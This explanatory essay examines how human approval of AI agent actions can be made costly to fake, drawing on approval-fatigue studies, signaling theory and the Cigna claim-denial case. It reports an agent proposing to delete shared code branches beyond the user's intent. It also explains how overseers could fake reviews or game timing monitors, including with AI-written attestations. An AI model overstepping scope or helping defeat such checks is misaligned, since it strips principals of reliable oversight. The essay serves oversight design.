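# Designing human approvals of AI actions that are costly to fake

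## Approval gates and what a click on "approve" reveals

An approval gate is a point where an AI system stops until a person approves or rejects the action it proposes. Much practical advice on using AI safely relies on these gates, usually under the name "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes governance frameworks that require people who use high-risk AI systems to keep meaningful control and make the final decisions. It also warns that an overseer's presence does not make the oversight reliable.

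Many software developers now meet approval gates in their daily work because they use coding agents, which are AI systems that write programs and, in doing so, run commands, read files and install software. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 31% of developers used such agents and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 in which 59% did. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a typical gate. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent's Manual mode makes it stop and ask before most actions that edit files, reach the network or run shell commands, which are text instructions to the operating system.

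Suppose a developer tells the agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent lists the branches on the shared server, works out a pattern that matches the old ones, and proposes a command that deletes every match. The developer may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A prompt shows the command, and the developer can approve or reject it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) adapts this example from a real case in the company's internal log of agent misbehavior.

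### Genuine review and ratification

The overseer is the person who answers the prompt. An overseer who reads the command, notices that it points at the shared server, and looks up which branches match has carried out a genuine review, meaning a check close enough that a serious error would probably have changed the decision. If the overseer instead sees a familiar-looking line of text and clicks "approve", they have only ratified the action, meaning they approved it without such a check.

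This definition depends on what the overseer would have done if the action had been bad. Most proposed actions are fine, and in those cases both overseers approve and the same command runs, so the outcome can't be used to distinguish them. Even a bad action may not reveal the difference, because a careful overseer sometimes misses things too.

That matters because other people usually rely on the approval. Such a person, called the principal here, could be an employer who lets agents work on company systems because an engineer signs off on each step, a regulator, or a colleague whose branch is about to be deleted. The principal was not watching the engineer's screen, and would not learn much from watching it because attention is hard to see. At best the principal gets a record that a named person approved a given action, and often there is no record. Only 20% of the 203 developers Wu and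 colleagues surveyed said that they log or audit what their agents do.

The principal also cannot safely infer from an overseer's general conscientiousness that they reviewed a particular action. In the same survey, 64% of developers said they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write and 67% among everyone else, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers on safety-critical systems reported more approval without close review than other developers did for six of the seven types of action. These data are self-reported and the sample does not represent developers at large, but people have little reason to exaggerate how often they approve actions without close review.

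Reading the prompt is also not always enough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approval prompts show commands but not their effects on the file system. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. An overseer who reads the prompt carefully but doesn't open the script has approved that code without reviewing it.

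### Anthropic's test with 1,053 testers

People who answer many approval prompts tend to stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) directly measures its effect on an approval gate.

The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what the testers understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no harm. The swapped prompt is a planted error, a bad action inserted on purpose to test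 the overseer.

The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews each proposed action in place of the person, and it blocked 937, or 89%. These included 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so they added very little as a backup to it.

The catch rate also depended on how many prompts testers had already seen. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat.

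The testers were working in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose, and might read a command more closely if it could wipe out a week of their own work. But they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. Each person saw only one planted command, so the 13.6% is a group rate and doesn't show how carefully any individual reviews. The same rate would result if about one tester in seven reviewed everything and the rest reviewed nothing, or if every tester properly reviewed about one prompt in seven. The 17% and 5% therefore also come from different people, and some of the decline could reflect who ended up in the long sessions. Anthropic also didn't report how often testers rejected safe commands, which one would want to know before comparing them with any other kind of check.

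The company was also testing its own product, in an article announcing that the product would become the default. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison accepted the main point about fatigue. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he noted that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. He also asked for more independent confirmation of the company's separate claim about attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads.

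An independent experiment from the same month suggests that the 13.6% rate does not hold at every approval gate. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Of its 18 actions, 7 went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action individually blocked 59.6% of this overreach. They saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and had just answered questions about which kinds of action they would want an assistant to take. The actions were also milder than a destructive command, and some were arguably welcome, since 88% of these participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. The two rates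 therefore measure different things. Still, people seem to have much more room to review actions in a short session with readable prompts than after approving dozens of shell commands in an afternoon.

Anthropic took most routine approvals away from people, but it still recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that real customers depend on. Auto mode also falls back on manual approval when it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Human approval therefore remains where a mistake would do the most harm, which is also where the principal has the most reason to ask whether the overseer looked at the action before approving it.

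### Why a high approval rate proves little

The same article reports that, in ordinary use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March. However, they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic grants that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high approval rate suggests many users click by reflex.

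Taken alone, the 97% cannot carry that conclusion. Let p be the AI error rate, the share of proposed actions that ought to be rejected, and let q be the detection rate, the share of those bad actions that the overseer catches. If the overseer never rejects a good action, then

approval rate = 1 − pq.

An approval rate of 97% means that pq, the agent's error rate times the share of errors the overseer catches, is 0.03, but we can't infer p or q from the approval rate alone. The rate is the same whether the overseer catches every error of an agent that errs 3% of the time or 13.6% of the errors of an agent that errs about 22% of the time. The better the agent, the less we can learn from the rate. If one action in a thousand is bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of prompts and a person who never looks approves 100%. A principal would need thousands of decisions, plus an independent estimate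 of p, to tell which of the two they employ.

The rejected plans show that users do not automatically approve everything Claude Code proposes. But a plan contains many choices, and rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for a different one, so plans may give users more to object to. The gap between 39% and 3% could come from a higher p, a higher q or both.

Approving nearly every request can also be sensible, if the reviewer saves their attention for the ones that could do damage. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.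 Someone who does this will have a very high approval rate and may be an excellent overseer. But people may not do it in practice, since the planted commands in Anthropic's test were the kind that should have prompted a closer look, and most testers approved them. The test could expose these lapses because the experimenters knew which prompt was bad, and ordinary usage data don't include that information.

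According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions begin with the checks off. For a principal, this is in one respect better than reflexive clicking, because anyone can find a setting that disables the gate, whereas unread approvals look like real reviews.

### Reviewers who see the same agents for months

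Whether reviewers change over months is harder to establish than approval fatigue within a session. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) investigated this using public records of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a reviewer must accept before they take effect. The data cover 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents in projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, for a total of 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025. Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in chronological order, split them at the midpoint and compared the halves.

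Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the early half to 36.8% in the late half. When the researchers instead divided each reviewer's history into tenths, the rate rose from 27.9% in the first to 42.4% in the last. Reviewers' comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the number of words in comments fell by 28%. The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Only 52% of reviewers became more approving, and 28% became less so.

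Yu and colleagues weigh three explanations. Reviewers may have correctly learned that the agents deserve more trust. They may have been deliberating under a growing backlog, which would explain the delays. Or they may have fallen into a habit of approving without much inspection. The researchers favor habit, mainly because approvals and comments moved in opposite directions within the same person (a correlation of −0.56). They argue that a reviewer who had merely come to trust the agents would approve more often but inspect as deeply as before. They attribute the longer delays to pull requests waiting in a queue.

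The comments seem to be weaker evidence than this suggests. Reviewers mostly comment on what is wrong, so better code would draw fewer comments even if the reviewer stayed just as attentive. Approvals also come with fewer complaints than requests for changes, which would produce part of the correlation even if effort didn't change.

The other checks narrow the possible explanations but don't settle the question. The size of pull requests stayed flat, so later ones were probably not just easier. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, which is evidence against a general loosening of standards. A reviewer's accumulated experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, though the two rise together for any one person and are hard to separate. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the study has no direct measure of whether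 the agents' code improved. If it did, rising approval could be entirely rational. As with the 97%, p is unknown, and it may be changing.

### Something a non-reviewer could not supply

The principal could ask for more than a click. An attestation is anything the overseer supplies as evidence of genuine review, and a click is a poor one because it takes the same effort whether or not the overseer looked. Economists study this problem in signaling theory, which concerns actions that reveal what others cannot see.

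Overseers who are asked to explain a decision can repeat the AI's reasons instead of giving their own. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 practitioners of causal inference (working out from data what causes what) analyze a dataset with an AI agent and recommend a policy. A coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favor for each of several judgment calls. On the analytical choices, participants went along with the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

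These were experts working on a substantial task, most of them apparently in good faith, and a principal who read their justifications would have had trouble telling which judgments were the experts' own. An overseer who wanted to hide that they had approved an action without checking it could presumably do at least as well by asking the agent to write the justification. What could an overseer who checked the action provide that one who hadn't could not produce without doing about as much work as the check itself?

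## When an attestation separates those who reviewed from those who did not

An attestation is evidence of review only if people who reviewed the action supply it more often than people who did not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, gives how much more likely the principal should consider it that the action was reviewed.

Suppose overseers review 30% of the actions that reach them, reject 5% of those, and approve everything else without looking. Out of 1,000 actions, they approve 285 of the 300 they review and all 700 they don't. So 285 of the 985 approvals, or about 29%, followed a review. Seeing an approval should therefore lower a principal's estimate of the chance of review from 30% to about 29%, because only overseers who looked ever reject anything. A rejection would prove that a review took place, at least until overseers realize this and start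 rejecting some actions at random.

Suppose the principal asks for an attestation with each approval, and 90% of overseers who reviewed the action supply an acceptable one, compared with 10% of those who did not. Acceptable attestations would then accompany about 257 of the 285 approvals that followed a review and 70 of the 700 that did not, so an approval with one has about a 79% chance of being genuine. The improvement comes from the nine-to-one ratio between the two rates. The chance also depends on how often overseers review, and if they reviewed only 5% of actions, the same attestation would raise it to only 31%.

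These figures depend on the 90% and 10% rates staying fixed. In practice, overseers who want the principal to accept their approvals will look for easier ways to produce whatever the principal accepts, and the two rates will move closer together unless something prevents it.

### When a bare statement is enough

Game theorists call a message cheap talk when sending it is free and affects people only through how others respond to it. Ticking a box labeled "I have reviewed this action" is a nearly pure example.

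Cheap talk can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe a company that wants to give a new employee, Sally, a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low. If the wrong job would bore or overwhelm her, Sally has no reason to lie, and the company can simply ask about her ability. But if the demanding job pays better and the company can't easily monitor performance, Sally wants that job whatever her ability. She will then claim high ability in either case, and the company learns nothing from the claim. As Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 4*, the same holds whenever a sender always prefers one of the receiver's two possible responses. There is then no informative equilibrium, where an equilibrium is a situation in which nobody gains by changing only their own behavior.

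Like Sally with the better-paid job, many overseers benefit from seeming careful whether or not they were. But a developer who approves commands on their own laptop has no one to fool, and two colleagues who would both spend the weekend repairing a deleted branch can usually believe each other.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes the cases between these extremes. In its model, the sender knows a number, which here could be how thoroughly an overseer checked an action, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sender wants the receiver to believe the number is slightly higher than it is, but not much higher, perhaps because the receiver, here the principal, would then rely too heavily on the review. In every equilibrium, the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the number falls in, and the reports can be more informative when the sender's and receiver's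 interests are closer.

In the standard textbook case, every value is equally likely and both sides' losses grow with the square of the error. Each range is then 4b wider than the one below it. If b is 0.05, the most detailed report possible has three grades, with boundaries at about 0.13 and 0.47. An overseer whose true value is 0.4 wants the principal to believe 0.45, but the only higher grade is the top one, which the principal takes to mean about 0.73. That is so far above 0.45 that the overseer prefers the honest middle grade, which the principal takes to mean 0.3. Once b reaches 0.25, even two grades are too many, and the report becomes uninformative. A principal who asks for a percentage will therefore get less precision than the answer suggests.

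In Sobel and Crawford's model, the sender already has the information, whereas an overseer first has to decide whether to get it. Pei's *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2015) studies a version of the model in which the sender makes that decision before communicating.

A sender with a fixed preference can sometimes also make a credible comparison. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller with two goods wants the buyer to take either one and doesn't care which. The seller can truthfully say which is better, which raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, an overseer who wants the principal to accept two approvals might honestly say which of the actions they checked more closely. Such honesty looks fragile, though, because a seller who earns the same from every message has no more reason to tell the truth than to lie. Wolitzky notes that a slight private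 preference could then determine which message the seller sends.

Farrell and Rabin also note that real people seem to lie less than game theory suggests. Some overseers will refuse to tick a box confirming they read something they did not. But this reluctance probably weakens once ticking the box becomes a habit, because it no longer feels like making a statement.

### Spence's job applicants

If the principal can't rely on shared interests or scruples, the message has to be harder for some people to send than for others. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) analyzed this for an employer who can't tell how productive applicants are until some time after hiring them. Each worker in one group produces 1, and each worker in the other produces 2. Any of them can acquire an amount y of education, which in this example doesn't raise their output. Education costs a less productive worker y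 and a more productive worker y/2, counting time and psychological strain as well as money.

Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. Everyone will acquire either 0 or y*, since any more would add cost without raising the wage. A less productive worker nets 1 without education and 2 − y* with it, and so acquires none if y* is above 1. A more productive worker nets 1 without it and 2 − y*/2 with it, and so acquires y* if y* is below 2. If the requirement is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers acquire the education, and the employer's belief that education indicates productivity is correct. Economists call this a separating outcome, because different kinds of sender behave differently. In a pooling outcome, all senders behave the same way, so their behavior doesn't reveal which kind they are.

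Spence called it a critical assumption that signaling costs more for less productive workers. Raising the cost for everyone does not improve the sorting. In his example, an education requirement of 1.9 separates the two groups no better than one of 1.1, but productive workers pay more to meet it. If the groups are equal in size, everyone would be better off without signaling, because the employer would then pay each worker the average of 1.5. With signaling, less productive workers get 1 and the others keep less than 1.5 after paying for their education.

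Spence also described a requirement that everyone meets. Suppose the employer pays the average of 1.5 to anyone with the required education and 1 to anyone without it. If the education costs every worker less than the extra 0.5 in pay, they all acquire it, and the employer learns nothing about any of them. The requirement persists because any worker who skipped the education would lose more in pay than they saved. This can happen even when education costs both groups the same.

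A compulsory review form can also leave the principal unable to tell who reviewed the action, because everyone fills it in and everyone's answers look alike. Even then, no single overseer can stop filling it in, since the system blocks approvals without it.

In Spence's job market, workers' productivity is fixed before they choose their education, so the signal only has to reveal a hidden type to the employer. An overseer at an approval gate decides at each prompt whether to review, which is a hidden action. The reward for a good attestation therefore has to make up for the effort of reviewing as well as the effort of proving that the review happened. Overseers also have hidden types, since an experienced engineer may check a command in seconds that would take a novice half an hour.

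Principals also get less feedback than employers do. Spence's employer eventually learns how productive each hire is, and revises any mistaken belief about education. Most AI actions turn out fine whether or not an overseer reviewed them. A principal therefore seldom finds out whether the review happened, and a worthless attestation could stay in use for years before anyone noticed.

The principal has one advantage over the employer in Spence's model, which assumes that people apply for jobs too rarely to build a reputation for honest signaling. An overseer may answer hundreds of prompts for the same principal, who can investigate a few of the answers and use the results to judge the rest.

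### Screening

Spence's applicants choose their education before the employer makes an offer. In screening, the uninformed party moves first and offers options or tests designed to make people reveal which type they are. *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) examines insurers that can't tell high-risk customers from low-risk ones. An insurer that offered full cover at the price for low risks would attract both groups and lose money. Insurers can instead offer full cover at a high price and partial cover at a lower rate. High-risk customers expect to claim more often, so they choose full cover, while low-risk customers accept partial cover for the better rate. The partial cover has to be limited enough that high-risk customers don't want it.

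The low-risk customers are worse off under this arrangement. They would buy full cover at a fair price if they could prove that they were low-risk, and their loss doesn't benefit the high-risk customers. Careful overseers are in a similar position, since they have to prove that they did their reviews only because others fake them.

Rothschild and Stiglitz also found that the market may have no equilibrium. When high-risk customers are few, a rival insurer can draw customers away from the separating contracts by offering a single contract that everyone prefers. This problem comes from competition between insurers, so an employer that sets the rules for its own approval gates doesn't have it.

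Most attestations at approval gates involve screening, because the principal designs the form, the test or the menu of review levels that overseers choose from. Whether the principal or the overseer moves first, the overseer compares what they get from reviewing with what they get from faking.

### The engagement condition

Let B be what an overseer gains when the principal accepts their attestation, such as pay, a good record or permission to get on with the job. Reviewing the action costs r. Attesting costs a_R for an overseer who reviewed and a_N for one who did not. The pass rates s_R and s_N are the chances that the principal accepts an attestation from an overseer who reviewed and from one who did not.

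An overseer who reviews can expect to gain s_R·B − r − a_R, and one who fakes a review can expect s_N·B − a_N. Reviewing is at least as attractive when

s_R·B − r − a_R ≥ s_N·B − a_N,

which rearranges to the engagement condition:

(s_R − s_N)B ≥ r + a_R − a_N.

The left side is the additional reward that an overseer can expect from reviewing, and the right side is the additional cost.

Suppose the overseer's time is worth a dollar a minute, reviewing and then attesting costs $10, and faking costs $1. If the principal accepts 90% of genuine attestations and 50% of fakes, reviewing is at least as worthwhile as faking only when 0.4B is at least $9, where B is the value of an accepted attestation to the overseer. B must therefore be at least $22.50. If an AI assistant can write a plausible attestation for free and its fakes pass 80% of the time, the acceptance rates differ by only 0.1 and reviewing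 costs the full $10 more than faking, so B must be at least $100.

| Situation | r + a_R | a_N | s_R | s_N | Smallest B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $10 | $1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | $22.50 |
| Faking becomes free | $10 | $0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | $25 |
| Fakes pass more often | $10 | $1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | $90 |
| AI assistant does both | $10 | $0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | $100 |
| Fakes seldom pass | $10 | $1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | $11.25 |
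| Everyone spends five more minutes | $15 | $6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | $22.50 |

The assistant does most of its damage by making fakes more convincing. Saving the faker a dollar raises the required reward by only $2.50, while the higher pass rate alone raises it to $90. If fakes passed as often as genuine attestations, no reward would be large enough unless faking cost as much as reviewing.

By Bayes' rule, what the principal can infer from an accepted attestation depends on the ratio s_R/s_N, while the overseer's incentive to review depends on the difference s_R − s_N. If a test is so hard that only 9% of overseers who review and 1% of those who don't pass it, the ratio is still nine to one, so a pass raises the probability that the overseer reviewed to 79%, as before. But the difference falls from 0.8 to 0.08. Overseers who know they will probably fail even if they review have little reason to do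 so, and with the costs in the starting case, B would have to be $112.50 instead of $11.25.

Some actions also take much longer to check than others. If B is $22.50 and the form takes everyone a minute, then at the starting pass rates it is worth reviewing any action that takes up to nine minutes to check. An action that takes twenty minutes would need a B of $50. If every approval earns the same reward, overseers will review the actions that are quick to check and fake their reviews of the slow ones, which are often the ones a principal most wants reviewed.

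When the condition holds for every overseer and every action, nobody has a reason to fake, so every overseer reviews and an accepted attestation no longer distinguishes one from another. This is good for the principal but not entirely stable, because a principal who never finds a fake will be tempted to stop examining attestations closely, and s_N will start to rise.

The condition also explains why a bare click is sometimes enough. An overseer who would personally suffer from a bad action benefits from reviewing it, and we can subtract that benefit from r. If the benefit exceeds the effort, r is negative and the overseer will review even when B is zero. Sally is in a similar position when the wrong job would make her miserable.

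All of this assumes that overseers weigh costs and rewards at least roughly. Someone who has approved fifty prompts in a row may click without weighing them, and a larger reward won't change that unless something reminds them of the reward.

### The cost of faking and the cost of honesty

In the engagement condition, a higher a_N helps the principal and a higher a_R hurts, so an attestation works best when it places a heavy burden on a faker and none on an honest overseer. Many people instead believe that signals are honest because they are burdensome to send, an idea that became popular in large part through biology.

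The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that a peacock's tail is a reliable sign of quality because it is a handicap that only a strong bird could survive. Fraser (2011) points out in *Costly signalling theories* that this first version implied that every male carries the same burden and the weak ones die of it, whereas real displays vary from one animal to the next. Zahavi revised the idea in 1977 so that each animal adjusts its display to what it can sustain. In 1990 Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in which honest signals evolve because increasing the display harms a low-quality male more than a high-quality one. Grafen concluded that the model vindicated Zahavi's Handicap Principle, and most biologists came to agree.

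Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that this was a misreading. Males in Grafen's model signal honestly because costs differ between strong and weak males, not because signaling is wasteful. Each male invests efficiently given its condition. Penn and Számadó conclude from later theoretical work that the costs honest signalers actually bear are neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty, and that honest signals can also evolve when signalers differ in how much they benefit.

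Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, give a general proof that honest signals need not be costly. For example, a chick begging its parents for food would like more than they want to give. The proof splits the chick's trade-off into the cost of begging honestly, the rate at which the cost rises if it asks for slightly more than the honest amount, and a curvature term. For honesty, the rise in cost must exactly cancel what the additional food is worth to the chick, and the curvature must ensure that the chick loses out by begging either more or less. The cost of honest begging itself can be positive, zero or even negative, in which case honest begging benefits the chick regardless of how the parents respond. When costs and benefits multiply instead of adding, the three parts are no longer independent of one another,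 but honest signals can still be free or beneficial.

The researchers also cite field evidence against the idea that honest signals must be a burden. Peacocks with longer trains take off faster than those with shorter ones, and begging calls burden chicks far less than biologists had often assumed. The proof describes honest equilibria but doesn't show that animals will reach one, and it can't be used to predict how much of a burden an honest signal will be in any particular species.

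Biologists still disagree about how much of Zahavi's idea to keep, but the disagreement hardly affects approval gates. Fraser, who defends a broad version of costly signaling theory, says its central claim is that signals can be reliable when deception is possible but doesn't benefit the deceiver. Számadó and colleagues likewise hold that the potential cost of cheating keeps signals honest. For an overseer, that potential cost is a_N plus the lower chance of passing, and someone who reviews never incurs it.

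Punishment is one way to impose such a cost. If one in twenty faked attestations is detected and costs the overseer $100, faking costs $5 more on average. In the starting case, this lowers the required B from $22.50 to $10, provided the principal never punishes honest overseers by mistake. Honest attesting can stay free, which is partly why the biologists John Maynard Smith and David Harper preferred not to call signals of this kind handicaps. Fraser argues that they belong with other costly signals, but accepts Maynard Smith and Harper's point that punishment needs its own explanation, because it takes time and effort from whoever does the punishing. A principal who announces penalties but finds investigations tedious may soon stop investigating, and overseers will notice.

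The economist Robert Frank applied similar reasoning to emotions in his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason*. He argued that people whose guilt keeps them from cheating make better partners, and that others can recognize them because emotions are hard to fake. If emotions were easy to fake, people would stop relying on them. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, doubts that faking is so hard, since many psychopaths seem trustworthy, and suggests that reputation may matter more than the signal. This objection questions how high s_N is in the engagement condition. A principal would have to measure s_N for any attestation, however hard it looks to fake.

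Some signals are easy for honest people to give and nearly impossible for anyone else. *The application of animal signaling theory to human phenomena* (Cronk, 2005) gives the example of speaking a local dialect fluently and with the right accent, which a native speaker does without effort and an outsider may never manage. *cheap signaling*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the similar case of intimate gossip about a celebrity, which a close friend can supply at once and a stranger would struggle to find out. The post contrasts this with a box of chocolates, which costs every suitor the same, so it has to be fairly expensive to put off the insincere ones.

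For the command that deletes old branches, asking the overseer which branches it will remove might have the same advantage. An overseer who has looked up the matches can answer in seconds. One who hasn't must either guess or look them up, which is a good part of the review. If guessing is free and works one time in ten, the required B is $12.50. The advantage disappears if the overseer can ask the agent for the list and paste it in without reading it, so a good question has to ask for something the overseer could learn only by doing the check.

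By contrast, a form that takes everyone five more minutes, whether or not they reviewed, adds $5 to both a_R and a_N. The two amounts cancel, so the required B stays at $22.50, as in the last row of the table, but the overseers lose nearly 17 hours over 200 approvals. With B at $22.50, the reviewer and the faker in the starting case each net $10.25, so a form that added more than about ten minutes would leave neither with a reason to attest, and they would probably look for a way around the gate.

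An equal burden can be useful in two situations. If fakes seldom pass and overseers are free to leave an action unattested, a small fee or delay will discourage people from faking, much as the price of the chocolates does. If the system makes everyone wait five minutes before approving, an overseer can spend that time on the review, so the review adds less time, though a faker can spend the wait answering email. Retyping the name of a command, ticking a row of boxes or pasting in a ticket number has neither advantage when everyone has to do it and everyone passes. These steps take as long for an overseer who reviewed the action as for one who did not, so the principal loses working time and gets no more reviews.

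## Time stamps, activity traces and signed approval records

The software behind an approval gate can easily record how long a prompt stayed open, how far the overseer scrolled, which files they opened and what they changed before approving. Reviewing an action produces most of these traces anyway, so an honest overseer does no extra work to supply them, and a_R is zero in the engagement condition.

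### What the traces can rule out

Traces are better at ruling out a review than at showing that one happened. Nobody reads a 400-line change in two seconds or checks a script without opening it. But the overseer may have read the change in another program before the prompt appeared, so the principal has to know where overseers normally read changes.

A long decision time is much weaker evidence that an overseer reviewed a change than a short one is that they didn't, because the overseer may have left the window open while doing something else. Suppose 30% of approvals of long changes follow a review, 98% of those take more than a minute, and 20% of the approvals without a review also take that long because something interrupts the overseer. By Bayes' rule, an approval given in under a minute has about a 1% chance of following a review, and a slower one has about a 68% chance.

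Other traces have similar gaps. If the overseer never scrolled, they did not see the bottom of a long change, but scrolling to the end takes a second and doesn't require reading. An edit is stronger evidence because the overseer must have looked at the part they changed, but the edit may be trivial, and most good actions don't need one.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking at patterns across many decisions. They propose three kinds of warning sign:

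- Review times fall while the approval rate stays the same, or don't rise as the agent's operations become more complex.
- The overseer disagrees with the agent less often as time passes or as the work gets harder.
- The overseer doesn't ask for more information when the stakes rise.

Comparing review time with complexity seems the most useful, because it doesn't require a fixed idea of how long a review should take. An expert may be fast on everything, but should still take longer over a database migration than over a corrected typo. Falling disagreement is harder to interpret, because the agent may have improved. The third sign would miss an overseer who looks things up without asking the agent.

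### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

Timing exposed apparent large-scale ratification at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, in a case that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023. Cigna uses a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", in which software checks whether the procedure on a bill matches a diagnosis for which Cigna considers it necessary. If it doesn't, the claim goes to a company doctor, who signs the denial. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. The doctor is therefore the overseer of an approval gate, and the proposed action is a refusal to pay.

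According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials at a time. The article doesn't explain how Cigna measured the 1.2 seconds, but the volume of denials is also evidence that reviews were short. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in those two months. Two months of full-time work is about 340 hours, so a doctor who did nothing else would have had about ten seconds per claim.

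Cigna disputes this account. It told the reporters that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, and in a later press release Cigna (2023) called the portrayal of PxDx inaccurate. In a longer statement on its website, Cigna says the process covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. The company adds that the software only matches codes, without algorithms or artificial intelligence, and that doctors have no incentive to deny claims.

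Patients have since brought a proposed class action. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not offer another. It said its doctors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. By then the judge had dismissed the patients' main claim but allowed two others to continue. The lawyers were still taking testimony when they filed the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) in August, and their proposed schedule for arguing class status runs into March 2027. No court has yet decided how long the doctors spent or whether it was long enough.

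Cigna's description doesn't mention doctors opening patients' medical records, so the dispute is partly about whether a proper review required that. The patient in ProPublica's opening example, himself a physician, had a $350 vitamin D test that confirmed he was deficient, but Cigna refused to cover it as not medically necessary. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial. An outside reviewer then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. A doctor who looked only at the codes could hardly have caught that error, even with ten minutes. Timing can show that nobody opened the record, but it takes medical judgment to decide whether the review required opening it.

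The patient could not have used the timing anyway, because a trace helps a principal only if the principal can see it. He received a letter signed by a named doctor, while Cigna held the records and sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared.

### When a trace becomes a target

Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is subject to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. The engagement condition is an example of how this happens.

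A trace that overseers don't know about can inform the principal but can't motivate the overseers to review. They expect any click to pass, so they believe s_R and s_N are equal and see no extra reward for reviewing. Suppose the principal announces that every approval of a long change must take at least a minute. Overseers who skip the review start waiting out the minute. If all of them do, a slow approval in the earlier example has about a 30% chance of being genuine instead of 68%, the same as if the principal had no timing data.

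An overseer who only waits before approving now passes the time-stamp check as reliably as one who reads, so no reward can make reviewing worthwhile unless waiting is just as burdensome. Other activity traces are at least as easy to fake. An overseer can hold down the scroll key, open and close every file, or have an AI assistant do both.

Review times that rise with an action's complexity are harder to fake than a minimum review time, because the overseer has to at least glance at each action to judge how complex it is. But an overseer can see the length of a change immediately, and waiting longer on longer changes would probably satisfy most monitoring software.

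A principal can preserve some of a trace's value by using it only to decide which approvals to investigate. If an approval was suspiciously fast, the principal would talk to the overseer or take a second look at the action. Overseers would still learn to avoid very fast approvals, but they could not be sure that avoiding them was enough.

Monitoring also has drawbacks for the people monitored. Mitchell and colleagues describe it as a form of workplace surveillance and note that employers could reuse the data in performance evaluations. An employer that rewards high output would then be using the same time stamps to push overseers to approve faster.

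### Forced delays and typed confirmations

A system can impose a minimum time before approval by keeping the "approve" button inactive for a while, instead of measuring how long an overseer takes. A delay can encourage review, but only to the extent that it inconveniences someone who doesn't intend to review.

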